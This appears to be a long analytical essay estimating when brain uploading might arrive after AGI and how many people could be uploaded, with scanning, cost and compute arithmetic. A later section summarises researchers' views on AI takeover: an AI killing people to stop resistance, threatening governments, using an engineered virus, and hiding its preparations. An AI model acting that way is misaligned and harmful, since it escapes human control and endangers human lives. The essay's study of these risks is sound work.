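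The first step is to work out the update rules from experiments on neurons grown in dishes. Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature before experiments can begin. In the best case, AI works out most of the rules by simulating molecules, and two batches are enough, one to help derive the rules and another to check them. That would take three to six months. If the simulations are not good enough, the estimate rises to three or four batches and six to twelve months. The cost is even less certain, because nobody knows how many measurements the rules require. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

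Researchers then test the whole method by scanning a mouse's brain, running the emulation and comparing its behaviour with that of real mice. If they stained for the wrong molecules or the update rules fail, they must correct the method and try again, which takes weeks or months each time. The author allows two to four months for this stage, assuming only one or two rounds.

The human scan takes another two to four months. Fixing, slicing, swelling and staining the tissue takes several weeks, however many people and robots help. After that, the speed depends on the number of microscopes. Scanning one brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, and scanning it in three months would take four times as many of both. These numbers assume that the fastest light microscopes can be combined with the sharpest form of expansion microscopy, which nobody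 has done yet. With the optics that researchers now use for the sharpest images, scanning one brain in a year would take about 900,000 microscopes.

The low ends of these estimates add up to seven months and the high ends to twenty. The author estimates about six months in total, presumably because the steps can overlap a little, but only if nearly everything works the first time and somebody spends about $10 billion on equipment. The author says that, more realistically, it could easily take more than a year. The estimate in the memo's summary is more cautious: "several years after AGI, but probably not several months after".

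The steps in the memo are meant to lead to a scan of one person's brain, together with rules for how it learns, which would be an upload rather than a generic emulation. The memo's author suspects that Schons's late-2040s emulation would have fixed connections and so could not learn. That may be unfair to Schons, who lists changes in wiring among the things any viable emulation must include, but his emulation would still not be of a particular person.

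The wait could be longer than the memo suggests, because its schedule is meant to start when AGI arrives but relies on abilities that the author attributes to superintelligence. If the gap between AGI and superintelligence is close to the 28 months that Metaculus forecasters expect after weak AGI, it would last longer than the brain research.

The time for testing also looks short, since errors in the update rules might take a year to show. The author thinks an emulation could run at up to about five times the speed of a living brain, so a year of its experience would take at least ten weeks to simulate. But comparing a simulated mouse with a living one over a year of life would take the full year, because the living mouse cannot be sped up. The author accepts that checking long-term behaviour is especially hard, and that cautious researchers might want to test monkeys before they scan a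 person.

### Why many forecasters expect a longer wait

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is unusually optimistic about what AI will do for medicine. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that powerful AI could achieve a hundred years' progress in biology and neuroscience within five to ten years. He expects cures for most mental illness and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. On an aggressive AI timeline, he writes, these advances might be complete 7 to 12 years from the essay's publication, between 2031 and 2036. He thinks uploading is "almost certainly possible in principle" but will probably take longer, citing "significant technological and societal challenges" without describing them.

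Some simple arithmetic helps to show why he and the memo's author differ. Let W be the years of ordinary research still needed, k the factor by which AI speeds it up, and F the years of growing cells, testing and scanning that nothing can shorten. The wait after powerful AI arrives is then

T = F + W/k.

A hundred years of progress in five to ten years means k is between 10 and 20. The memo suggests that F is about one year. If the neuroscientists' median of 2125 is right, W is about 99 years and T is between 6 and 11 years. If Schons's optimistic date is right, W is about 22 years and T is two or three years, though that date is for a generic emulation. The memo in effect treats k as enormous. If k is 1,000, even the neuroscientists' century of research takes about five weeks, so T is only slightly longer than F.

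The formula is crude, because AI will not speed up every task equally and some of the neuroscientists may have allowed for help from AI in their dates. Still, it shows that Amodei and the neuroscientists could both be roughly right. Someone who accepts the memo's estimates for cells and microscopes could still expect to wait ten years if they doubt that AI will cut the time spent thinking to almost nothing.

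Metaculus forecasters also expect a long wait. Their combined forecast on the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* was 1.5% in December 2024, 1% in November 2025 and 4.5% by mid-2026. Only 85 people had answered by then, so a few newcomers with high forecasts could have caused much of the rise.

The Metaculus figure of 4.5% can be reconciled with a job that might take little more than a year, because several things have to happen within those five years. Suppose there is a 60% chance that superintelligence follows AGI soon enough, a 40% chance that somebody then spends billions of dollars on uploading a person, and a 30% chance that the method works in the time left. Multiplying these illustrative numbers gives about 7%, not far from the Metaculus figure.

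Funding may be a bigger obstacle than it first appears. Before AGI, a company might build emulations for the work they could do, but the memo argues that after AGI, ordinary AI would do nearly any intellectual work far more cheaply than an emulated human could. Uploading would then depend on people who want it for its own sake, such as patients who hope to go on living, and on governments allowing a scan that destroys the brain.

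*AI 2027* gives by far the earliest date. *Brain uploading by October 2028* (Clark, 2025), a post to an online discussion group, reports that the scenario's timeline lists brain uploading as an emerging technology from April 2028 and an existing one from October 2028. The team called the scenario their best guess at one of many possible futures. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that they wanted it to be "as plausible as possible" for something so detailed. Detailed scenarios are nearly always wrong somewhere, and the uploading date is a small part of this one.

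The October 2028 date falls roughly a year after the breakthroughs assumed for 2027, which is about the same delay as in the memo's more realistic estimate. The date is so early because it assumes superintelligence arrives early. As of December 2026, October 2028 is less than two years away and nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain, so superintelligence would have to arrive within months for an upload to follow by then. If superintelligence arrives in the early 2030s, the same delay puts uploading in the early or middle 2030s.

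In one of the AI 2027 scenario's two endings, the technology comes too late for almost everyone. *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025) quotes the passage in which an AI kills nearly all of humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030 and robots scan the victims' brains "for future study or revival".

### Could superintelligence avoid the physical work?

Schons doubts that AI can speed up tissue handling much. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) supports his view, since it identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms, and an AI cannot collect that data by reasoning alone.

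It could, however, direct machines that do. With twelve times as many microscopes and robots, a scan that took a year would take about a month, not counting the weeks of chemistry. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence rapidly industrialises the United States and has many robots built. If anything like that happened, a shortage of microscopes or technicians would not delay uploading for long.

But extra equipment can't speed up steps that have to run their course. A hundred thousand dishes of young neurons take as long to mature as one dish. If the work required thirty consecutive steps of at least two weeks each, it would take at least about 14 months, however clever the AI was. Such physical limits can rule out uploading within weeks of superintelligence, but they cannot by themselves explain a delay of decades.

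A longer delay would more likely come from researchers discovering that they have measured the wrong things, or too few of the hundreds of kinds of molecule that Schons thinks a model might need. Dyes in expanded tissue can show four to six kinds of molecule at a time, and repeated staining can bring the total to about 20. If an upload needed 200, technicians would have to stain and image the same tissue at least 34 times, far more than the method can now manage. The six-to-twenty-month schedule would then not hold, at least until somebody invented a better way to label molecules.

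Superintelligence might invent one, or might replace slicing and staining altogether. The memo's author is sceptical about a fundamentally better scanner. The brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and describing each one takes roughly 100 bits:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 100 bits = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 2 petabytes.

The information is spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, in details as small as 15 nanometres. Some of it might be predictable from a person's genes or from other people's brains, but what they have learned in their lifetime is presumably stored in their own synapses, and a scanner would have to read it there. The author reviews the known alternatives and finds none that comes close. Functional MRI resolves details of about a tenth of a millimetre, which is thousands of times too coarse. Some laser microscopes resolve details a hundred times smaller than that but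 reach only about a millimetre into living brain. X-rays can image preserved tissue without slicing it, at a resolution better than 40 nanometres, but only in specimens a few hundredths of a millimetre across, and imaging a human brain at the present pace would take millions of years. Another method gives every neuron a genetic barcode and reads the connections by sequencing, but a virus would first have to infect all 86 billion neurons while the person was alive.

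This is a good case against existing methods, but a weaker one against methods nobody has thought of. The author calls the limits on information "brutal" and suggests that no channel could carry so much data out of a living brain without damaging it. But 2 petabytes over a month is only about 6.6 gigabits a second, which a good office network cable can carry. The harder problem is getting a sensor close to every synapse without harming the tissue. Swarms of tiny machines like those Chalmers imagined might do it, though the author admits to not having looked into them very hard. Nobody has shown that such machines are impossible or worked out how to build them.

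A better scanner would bring the first upload forward by less than one might expect, because the human scan it would shorten takes only two to four months in the memo's schedule. Researchers would still have to test the new scanner on animals and spend three to twelve months working out the update rules. AI could save more time by working out those rules in simulation. Simulating the molecules at a synapse currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as growing and testing a real neuron, but simulation depends on software and computing power, where superintelligence should help most. Even then, the memo's author thinks somebody would have to grow at least one batch of real neurons to check the answer.

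### Dates for the first upload

The Metaculus median forecast for general AI is November 2030. If powerful AI arrives then, the formula T = F + W/k gives a date between late 2032 and late 2041 for the first upload. The earliest part of that range uses Schons's optimistic date for a generic emulation, so the later part is more plausible for a particular person. If powerful AI arrives in 2036 instead, the range shifts to about 2038–2047. If somebody holds AI back permanently, the forecasts for ordinary research apply, which range from the late 2040s for a generic emulation to 2125 or later for something like an upload.

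The Metaculus median of November 2073 is hard to reconcile with any of this. It is 43 years after the site's median for AGI, which is a very long time for superintelligence to spend on a problem that people have already divided into steps. Some of the predictions may be old, since the question opened in 2019. Forecasters may also have sensibly allowed for futures in which governments ban the work, a disaster interrupts it, or nobody wants to pay for it, which would make the date later than a purely technical estimate.

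A typical person alive today can expect to die in the 2060s. A first upload in the 2030s or 2040s would come well before then, but one in 2073 would probably come too late for them.

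## How soon after the first upload could many people be uploaded?

Suppose the first upload succeeds in 2035, at a laboratory with enough microscopes to scan perhaps one more person a year and enough chips to run one or two uploads. Everyone else alive in 2035 has lived to see uploading arrive but can't use it until somebody builds far more capacity to scan and run brains.

### Scanning a million brains

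A convenient unit here is the microscope-year, the work that one microscope does in a year. The LessWrong memo's optimistic figure for a human brain is 16,000 microscope-years. Scanning a million people in ten years would therefore take

1,000,000 × 16,000 ÷ 10 = 1.6 billion microscopes,

all running without a break for the whole decade. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, put the price of 962 suitable light microscopes at $100 million, or about $104,000 each. At that price, 1.6 billion of them would cost about $166 trillion, which is more than the whole world produces in a year. With the memo's 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers for each brain, a programme that scanned 100,000 brains a year would need 100 million to 200 million people, or robots that could do the same jobs.

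Other estimates are worse:

| Method and source | Microscope-years per human brain | Microscopes to scan a million people in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Light microscopes, the memo | 16,000 | 1.6 billion |
| Light microscopes, Collins and colleagues | 373,000 | 37 billion |
| Electron microscopes, the memo | 190,000 | 19 billion |
| Electron microscopes, Zanichelli and colleagues | 300,000 | 30 billion |
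| Electron microscopes, Collins and colleagues | 333,000 to 3.6 million | 33 billion to 360 billion |

The two figures for light microscopes differ by a factor of 23, although neither is pessimistic. Collins and colleagues assume that swelling the tissue barely distorts it, and they combine an expansion method with microscopes that nobody has yet used with it. Part of the gap may come from how far the tissue swells. They assume it swells 24-fold in each direction, which gives it more than three times the volume of tissue that swells 16-fold.

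The bulk of the swollen tissue would also be a problem. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calculates that a human brain expanded 24-fold would fill about 18 cubic metres, as much as 30 to 40 household fridges, and weigh about 19 tonnes. A million such brains would have about seven times the volume of the Great Pyramid, though laboratories could discard the gel as they worked.

### What a scan would cost

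Schons estimates that, at today's equipment prices, the first human connectome would cost $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. The first costs more because it includes buying the microscopes, while later scans mainly require tissue processing, data storage and computing. Even at $10 billion each, a million scans would cost more than eighty years of the world's present output.

For a human brain scan to cost $100,000, a price that many families or health services might manage, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Even a billion-dollar human connectome would require about one cent per neuron. Schons puts today's cost for small animals at about $100 per neuron, nearly a hundred million times more than the $100,000 scan would require. The first worm connectome, in the 1980s, cost about $16,500 per neuron. If costs kept falling at the average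 pace of the past forty years, a human scan would reach $100,000 in about 140 years.

The past pace is probably a poor guide, because most of the money went on proofreading, which AI is taking over. The remaining costs are imaging, chemistry and storage. Storage looks manageable because nobody needs to keep the raw images. Software could process them as they arrive and then delete them, leaving a finished map that Schons estimates at 1 to 10 petabytes. Storing that map on hard disks would cost $11,000 to $110,000 at 2023 prices. Collins and colleagues calculate that the raw images of one human brain would fill about 206 exabytes, which would cost $2.3 billion to keep at the same prices.

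Speeding up imaging would therefore help most. If microscopes worked a thousand times faster, 1.6 million of them could scan a million people in ten years. A factory housing that many microscopes would still be enormous, but a country could build it.

### Running the uploads

A finished scan is only data until a computer runs it. Schons estimates that a human emulation running at normal speed would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second, one to three petabytes of fast memory and some 20,000 graphics processors. Analysts usually count AI computing power in "H100-equivalents", after a chip made by Nvidia that has 80 gigabytes of memory. Dividing the memory an emulation needs by the memory of one chip gives a similar answer:

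1 to 3 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 12,500 to 37,500 chips.

Memory matters more than speed here because most neurons are silent most of the time. A simple program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although a typical neuron in the human cortex fires only a few times a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to reduce the computation needed by a couple of orders of magnitude, but the chips still have to store the state of every synapse.

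Their estimates leave out the long-term changes in synapses that learning requires. The memo includes them, which roughly doubles the memory needed per synapse. Storing numbers less precisely and deleting many of the weakest connections brings the memo's estimate back down to about 20,000 chips, within a range of 10,000 to 40,000. Deleting those connections might do no harm in a generic emulation, but in an upload it might erase some of the patient's memories.

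All these figures assume that fairly simple model neurons are good enough. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Zanichelli and colleagues discuss, estimated that an emulation would need between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much biological detail it required. At peak speed, one H100 would be fast enough for the lowest estimate, but a hundred million of them would be about ten million times too slow for the highest.

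AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. At 20,000 per upload, that is enough for 5,000 people if nobody uses the chips for anything else. With 1% of the chips, 50 uploads could run. When the research group Epoch AI counted the actual stock in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, it found more than 15 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 750 uploads.

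Electricity would run out too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100 equivalents need over 10 gigawatts. The 20,000 needed for one upload would therefore draw about 13 megawatts, roughly as much as ten thousand American homes. A million uploads running at once would use nearly four times the electricity the world now generates.

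However, an upload doesn't have to run all the time. Its operators could pause it and keep the data on ordinary disks, and a hundred uploads could take turns on one set of chips, each running for three or four days a year. That might be a strange life, but people who already had a good scan wouldn't die while waiting for more chips. People still waiting for a microscope could, so the shortage of scanning capacity is more urgent than the shortage of chips.

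### Could better chips or smaller models help?

Newer chips already help. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Schons's guide, so an emulation would fit on about 3,500 to 10,400 of them. Chips designed to imitate neurons might do even better, because they are event-driven. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Matching a human brain would take 75 of these systems by neuron count, but about 1,300 by synapse count.

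Distillation, or training a smaller AI model to reproduce what a larger one does, might save more computing power. Engineers would run the full upload, record its activity and train a smaller network to respond in the same way. Nobody knows how much this would save. If it cut the computing needed by a factor of a thousand, an upload would need only 20 chips, and the projected 100 million chips could run five million uploads.

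One objection to this is that engineers might first have to run the full upload for years to capture how a person's beliefs and feelings develop, which would use the chips they hoped to save. A more basic objection is that the compact network might be only a simulation of the person, like a chatbot trained on a diary. Distilling small parts of the brain separately and keeping the connections between them might avoid the second problem, though it would probably save fewer chips.

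### What forecasters expect

In Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019), forecasters predict the largest number of people who will be uploaded in any five-year period. An early median from 51 forecasters was about 177,000. Later medians from 52 forecasters were about 94,000 and 75,000.

Even the highest of these medians works out to fewer than 100 people uploaded a day, while about 170,000 people die each day. The forecasts vary enormously. When the median was 177,000, the middle half ranged from about 850 people to 31 million, and when it was 75,000, from about 300 to 16 million. Because so few people answered, the median can shift a lot when a few of them change their forecasts.

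The medians look low if superintelligence arrives in the 2030s and has the rest of the century to build microscopes. But Metaculus's median date for the first emulation is 2073, which would leave only 27 years for uploading to spread before 2100. Some forecasters may also expect emulations to remain generic, or expect few people to volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain.

Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019) collects forecasts of what it will cost to run an hour of the emulation's own experience. The median was about $7,200, down from about $13,500 in an older forecast. Only 41 people had answered, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from $110 to $368,000. They gave a 9% chance to a cost of more than a billion dollars an hour. For comparison, renting 20,000 chips at about $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. At the Metaculus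 median, a year of continuous experience would cost about $63 million, so the first uploads would need either very rich estates or a sponsor.

### How fast an economy run by superintelligence could grow

The calculations so far use present technology and prices, but superintelligence might change both. Unlike the steps towards the first upload, scans of different people can happen at the same time, so a thousand factories could scan a thousand brains at once. Factories already make more than a billion smartphones a year, so making a billion microscopes is plausible if robots can build them and there is enough demand. The electricity problem may also shrink. A living brain runs on about 20 watts, some 670,000 times less than the 13 megawatts above, so the same work can clearly be done far more efficiently.

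How long the expansion takes depends mainly on how quickly capacity doubles. Suppose the world can scan one person a year when the first upload succeeds. Reaching 100,000 people a year, the rate needed for a million in ten years, takes about 17 doublings. Reaching 62 million a year, roughly the number who now die, takes about 26. If d is the doubling time in years and N is the number of people scanned per year, the wait is

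T = d × log₂ N.

| Doubling time | Comparable trend | Years to reach 100,000 scans a year | Years to reach 62 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Computer chips under Moore's law | 33 | 52 |
| 1 year | DNA sequencing | 17 | 26 |
| 7.6 months | World AI computing power in 2025 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 months | Hypothetical robot-run industry | 4 | 6 |

The first two rows follow from Schons's guide. He estimates that closing a thousandfold gap in scale, like the one between a mouse brain and a human brain, takes about 20 years if costs fall as they did for computer chips, and perhaps less than ten if they fall as they did for DNA sequencing. The third row uses Epoch AI's estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. That happened without superintelligence, but it took hundreds of billions of dollars and an existing chip industry. Nothing comparable exists for brain-scanning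 microscopes, which manufacturers now make only in the hundreds.

Nobody has shown that a large physical industry can double every three months. Robots that build robots might do it for a while, until they ran short of energy or raw materials, or until the people or AI systems in charge preferred to use them for something else. Uploads would also compete with AI for chips. If a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 chips, the 20,000 chips that run one person could run more than a thousand copies of the model. An economy run by superintelligence could probably upload everyone eventually, but it would do so quickly only if someone who controlled its resources made that a priority.

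If the first upload comes in 2035, capacity would reach 100,000 people a year between 2039 and 2068, according to the table. Someone who is 40 in 2026 would be 53 in 2039 and 82 in 2068.

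## How could AI reduce the number of people, and who would survive?

Whether scans become widely available in 2039 or 2068, anyone waiting for one would first have to live through the arrival of advanced AI. AI could shrink the population in four main ways. An AI system could seize control and kill people in the process, people could use AI to create a deadly disease, states could go to war over the technology, or machines could gradually take over so much of the economy that many people could no longer support themselves. Uploading requires a great deal of industry, and these routes differ in how much industry they would leave behind as well as in how many people they would kill.

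### AI takeover

An AI could take over without killing anyone, so the death toll would depend on how it gained power and what it did afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three causes of death in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*.

Many people could die in a struggle for control. An AI not much more capable than people might kill many of them to stop them resisting, and failed takeover attempts could kill many too. Greenblatt thinks the struggle could kill most of humanity or almost nobody. Industrial growth after an AI takeover could also kill people as a by-product. If the AI built factories and power stations as fast as it could, it might boil the oceans or use up the living world for energy and materials. Finally, the AI might aim to kill people, or to alter them so thoroughly that it amounted to killing them. Training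 exposes an AI to a great deal of material about people, so it could end up with a distorted goal that concerns them. Greenblatt thinks this last cause is unlikely, with an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

Industrial growth contributes the most to his total. He starts with an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive and an 80% chance that a slight reason would be enough, or roughly 70% for both. After some adjustments, he puts the chance that growth kills a large share of humanity at about 25%, including a 15% chance of extinction. If growth does not cause extinction, he expects the struggle for control to kill about a quarter of people on average.

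With all three causes together, he arrives at a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of takeovers the average toll is about 35%, so the expected share of people who die is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

That average combines a 25% chance that nobody survives with a 75% chance that about two-thirds of people do. Greenblatt calls *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* "pretty low-effort". In the discussion under it, he later became slightly more pessimistic, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to about 35%.

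In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect no survivors. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is indifferent to people. It could burn plants and animals for energy. Even if it left them alone, it would eventually surround the Sun with solar collectors, and the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to act early, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another that might be a real rival. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever.

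The two do not claim to be certain. On the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison. A miracle cure is possible, but nobody should count on it. Lawfare's review objects that the argument depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. These objections mostly concern whether a takeover would happen, and they give less reason for optimism about what would follow one.

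Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied to Soares that a takeover is "reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths", but with a probability nearer 50% than 99%. He thinks the most likely cause of those deaths would be fighting among several powerful AIs, rather than indifference to people. AIs as a group would gain little by developing a few days faster, but one AI could take a much larger share from its rivals that way, so it might not slow down to keep the Earth habitable. A weaker AI might also threaten to kill people to make governments back down, and then carry out the threat.

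John Clark Levin, who also writes about AI, thinks the death toll would be either small or nearly total. People who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, so the AI would either lose early or exterminate them to end the threat. Defences also tend to fail all at once. An army can protect civilians from massacre until the enemy defeats it, and hospitals keep epidemic deaths low until they run out of beds and staff. Levin compares takeover to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everybody on board, while only a few kill something like 35% or 50%. He expects about 89% of people to die if a takeover happens.

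Levin's argument is strongest if the AI keeps growing more powerful, because it could later kill anyone it missed, and weaker if the AI still needs human workers or allies. Intermediate death tolls have also occurred in history. The Black Death, for example, killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, but no intelligence directed the plague, and it did not become deadlier over time.

An AI that killed everyone too soon would endanger itself. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that data centres rely on power grids that people run and repair, and that graphics processors last only five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. An AI with long-term goals would want to be sure that machines could do all this work before it killed the workers. It would have to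 practise, and people would be more likely to notice it practising chipmaking than to notice it lying. Its dependence on human workers would protect people only until robots could replace them, and the same robots would make mass uploading affordable.

### How much would it cost an AI to spare people?

Greenblatt's and Christiano's estimates rest partly on the premise that a secure AI could keep people alive using a tiny share of its resources. The main loss would come from delay. For each year an AI put off spreading through space, the expansion of the universe would carry a few more galaxies out of its reach. Greenblatt thinks that moving people into shelters before the environment became deadly would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could ever use. Christiano's range is a billionth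 to a trillionth. He notes that a trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on respecting gods they doubt exist and treating fictional characters well.

Yudkowsky replies with another comparison in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, which Arnault will not send you. Both comparisons are fair, because rich people do pay for plenty of cheap things they care about, and they ignore countless other requests that would cost them just as little. The AI would therefore have to care about people in particular to keep them alive, however little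 energy that took.

An AI that cares slightly about people might still not spare them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. If the shop has enough peaches, the shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that slightly preferred a world with people in it might always find a better use for the Earth. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up a billionth of whatever one has. He argues that most people would not wipe out an inhabited planet to gain an extra galaxy.

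Writers on AI risk disagree about whether training would produce an AI that cares enough about people to spare them. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, a web page for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. Soares thinks making it care a little is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that learning from human writing might be enough. People probably wouldn't want to destroy a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if they found one, and an AI trained on what people write might pick up the same reluctance. Nobody has been able to test this on a system that could get away with killing everyone.

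Another commenter argued that a superintelligence would see living bodies as wasteful. If each person needed 100 times their own weight in supplies and surroundings, that would be about eight tonnes of matter, which an ideal computer could use for an enormous amount of computation. But for eight billion people the total is 64 billion tonnes, or about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass. Whether that is a lot depends on whether the AI considers the absolute amount or the share, as in the disagreement about peaches.

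The premise seems sound for a single, patient AI that is firmly in control. It is much weaker if several AIs are competing, because one that stopped to build shelters could lose nearly everything to the others. It also doesn't cover people who die in the struggle for control, when sparing them might make the AI lose, and people alive today would face that struggle first.

### Engineered pandemics

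A group that wanted to create a dangerous disease might get some of the expertise it lacked from an AI system. The disease would kill some people directly. Others would die because hospitals were full, medicines had run out, or the workers who deliver food and keep the water clean were ill or afraid to leave home.

The influenza of 1918, a natural pandemic, killed perhaps 50 million people, about 3% of humanity. An engineered disease could be worse, but it would still have to spread from person to person. Frightened people avoid each other, governments close borders, and remote communities and islands have a good chance of escaping. AI could also help defenders detect an outbreak and develop vaccines, although the disease would already be spreading while they made and distributed them.

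Unlike other catastrophes, a pandemic does not damage buildings, so the microscopes and data centres needed for uploading would still be there afterwards. However, they would be short of trained staff.

A misaligned AI might use a disease as part of a takeover. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks that killing people to make a takeover easier is by far the most likely way for an AI to wipe out nearly everyone, and suggests it could use an engineered virus. An AI with robots could then attack the survivors by other means, which a terrorist group would struggle to do. Distance and isolation, the usual protections against disease, would give people more time but would not guarantee survival.

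### War over AI or with it

*AI 2027* describes how a race for AI could bring the United States and China close to war. As the American lead grows, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Some officials in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of the chips that American AI companies use. Diplomats begin to worry about nuclear deterrence, which works because each side expects the other to be able to strike back. If AI threatened to take away one country's ability to strike back, that country might feel pressed to act before losing it.

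A war between nuclear powers could kill hundreds of millions of people at once and many more through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, with under a billion deaths from the explosions, and sees no strong case that the cold caused by the smoke would kill far more. Climate modellers are much more pessimistic. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a full war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, over 60% of humanity, if international trade stopped.

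Much of the gap depends on what survivors would do. They could eat grain that now feeds livestock, switch to hardier crops and trade with countries that still had food. Greenblatt notes that the cold would come during rapid AI progress, which would have an unclear effect on the number of deaths. The commenter he was answering suggested that technology developed with AGI might prevent many of the deaths from famine, if someone chose to use it that way. But that technology and the power stations it runs on might also be targets. Given this uncertainty, Greenblatt's figure of a quarter looks too low to plan around.

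Countries far from the fighting, particularly in the Southern Hemisphere, would have the best prospects. But a war over AI would probably target data centres and chip factories, which are concentrated in a few rich countries. It could leave billions of people alive but destroy the equipment they would need for uploading.

### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control of their societies without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people to make and buy things, and governments need people to pay taxes.

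If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would depend less on people, even if no AI planned a takeover or disobeyed anyone. Wages would fall and people would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could ignore its citizens. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that put AI in charge, and the winners could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

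Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps living on a basic income or on shares they own, but they decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the world is richer than ever, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because nobody maintains the supply chains that bring them food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford to survive.

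Society could easily pay to prevent this. Giving eight billion people $10 a day would cost about $29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of today's world output but only 2.5% of an economy ten times as large. But as after a takeover, whoever controlled the economy would have to want to pay. Even then, $10 might not buy much food if data centres and solar farms competed with crops for land.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such accounts, notes that both assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose influence. That assumption seems open to question, because millions of voters who had just lost their jobs would have strong reasons to interrupt that progress and would still have most of their political power at the start.

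Gradual disempowerment might lower births more than it raises deaths. Kulveit and colleagues include companionship among the human roles that AI could take over, and people who preferred the company of machines would presumably have fewer children. The population would shrink slowly, since even if nobody had children, about 62 million deaths a year would reduce it by less than 1% in the first year. Fewer births also wouldn't change how long people alive today can expect to live. Of the four routes, this one is the most likely to leave most of them alive when uploading becomes possible, though perhaps without the money or political influence to get it.

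### Could survivors of a collapse still build the technology?

Most research on collapse asks whether the species would recover, and the answers are fairly hopeful. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters that kill half, 90% and 99.99% of humanity. She judged extinction unlikely even in the last case, which would leave about 800,000 people. Survivors could live for a while on leftover food and fuel while they learned to farm. Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, treats a failure to recover as a separate danger from extinction. That distinction matters for uploading because survivors who could grow wheat and repair tractors might keep the species alive but would still be far from being able to scan a brain.

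Scanning takes precise microscopes, special polymers and antibodies, robots or thousands of trained technicians, and uninterrupted electricity. Running the upload takes thousands of advanced chips. Chips may well be the hardest part to restore, because only a few companies can perform each step of making them, and their factories are scattered around the world. According to AI Impacts, engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

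A simple model shows why the size of the disaster matters so much. Suppose chipmaking has 20 essential steps, and that for each step there are ten people who know how to do it. If each person dies with probability f, the chance that at least one expert survives for every step is

(1 − f¹⁰)²⁰.

The chance that every step keeps at least one of its ten experts is about 98% if half of humanity dies, but only about 0.02%, or one in 5,000, if 90% die. The numbers of steps and experts are invented, and real survivors would have manuals, samples and working machines to learn from. But experts tend to live near each other, so a single bomb or outbreak could kill all ten. Judging by this model, a disaster that kills half of humanity might delay uploading by years, while one that kills 90% could delay it by generations.

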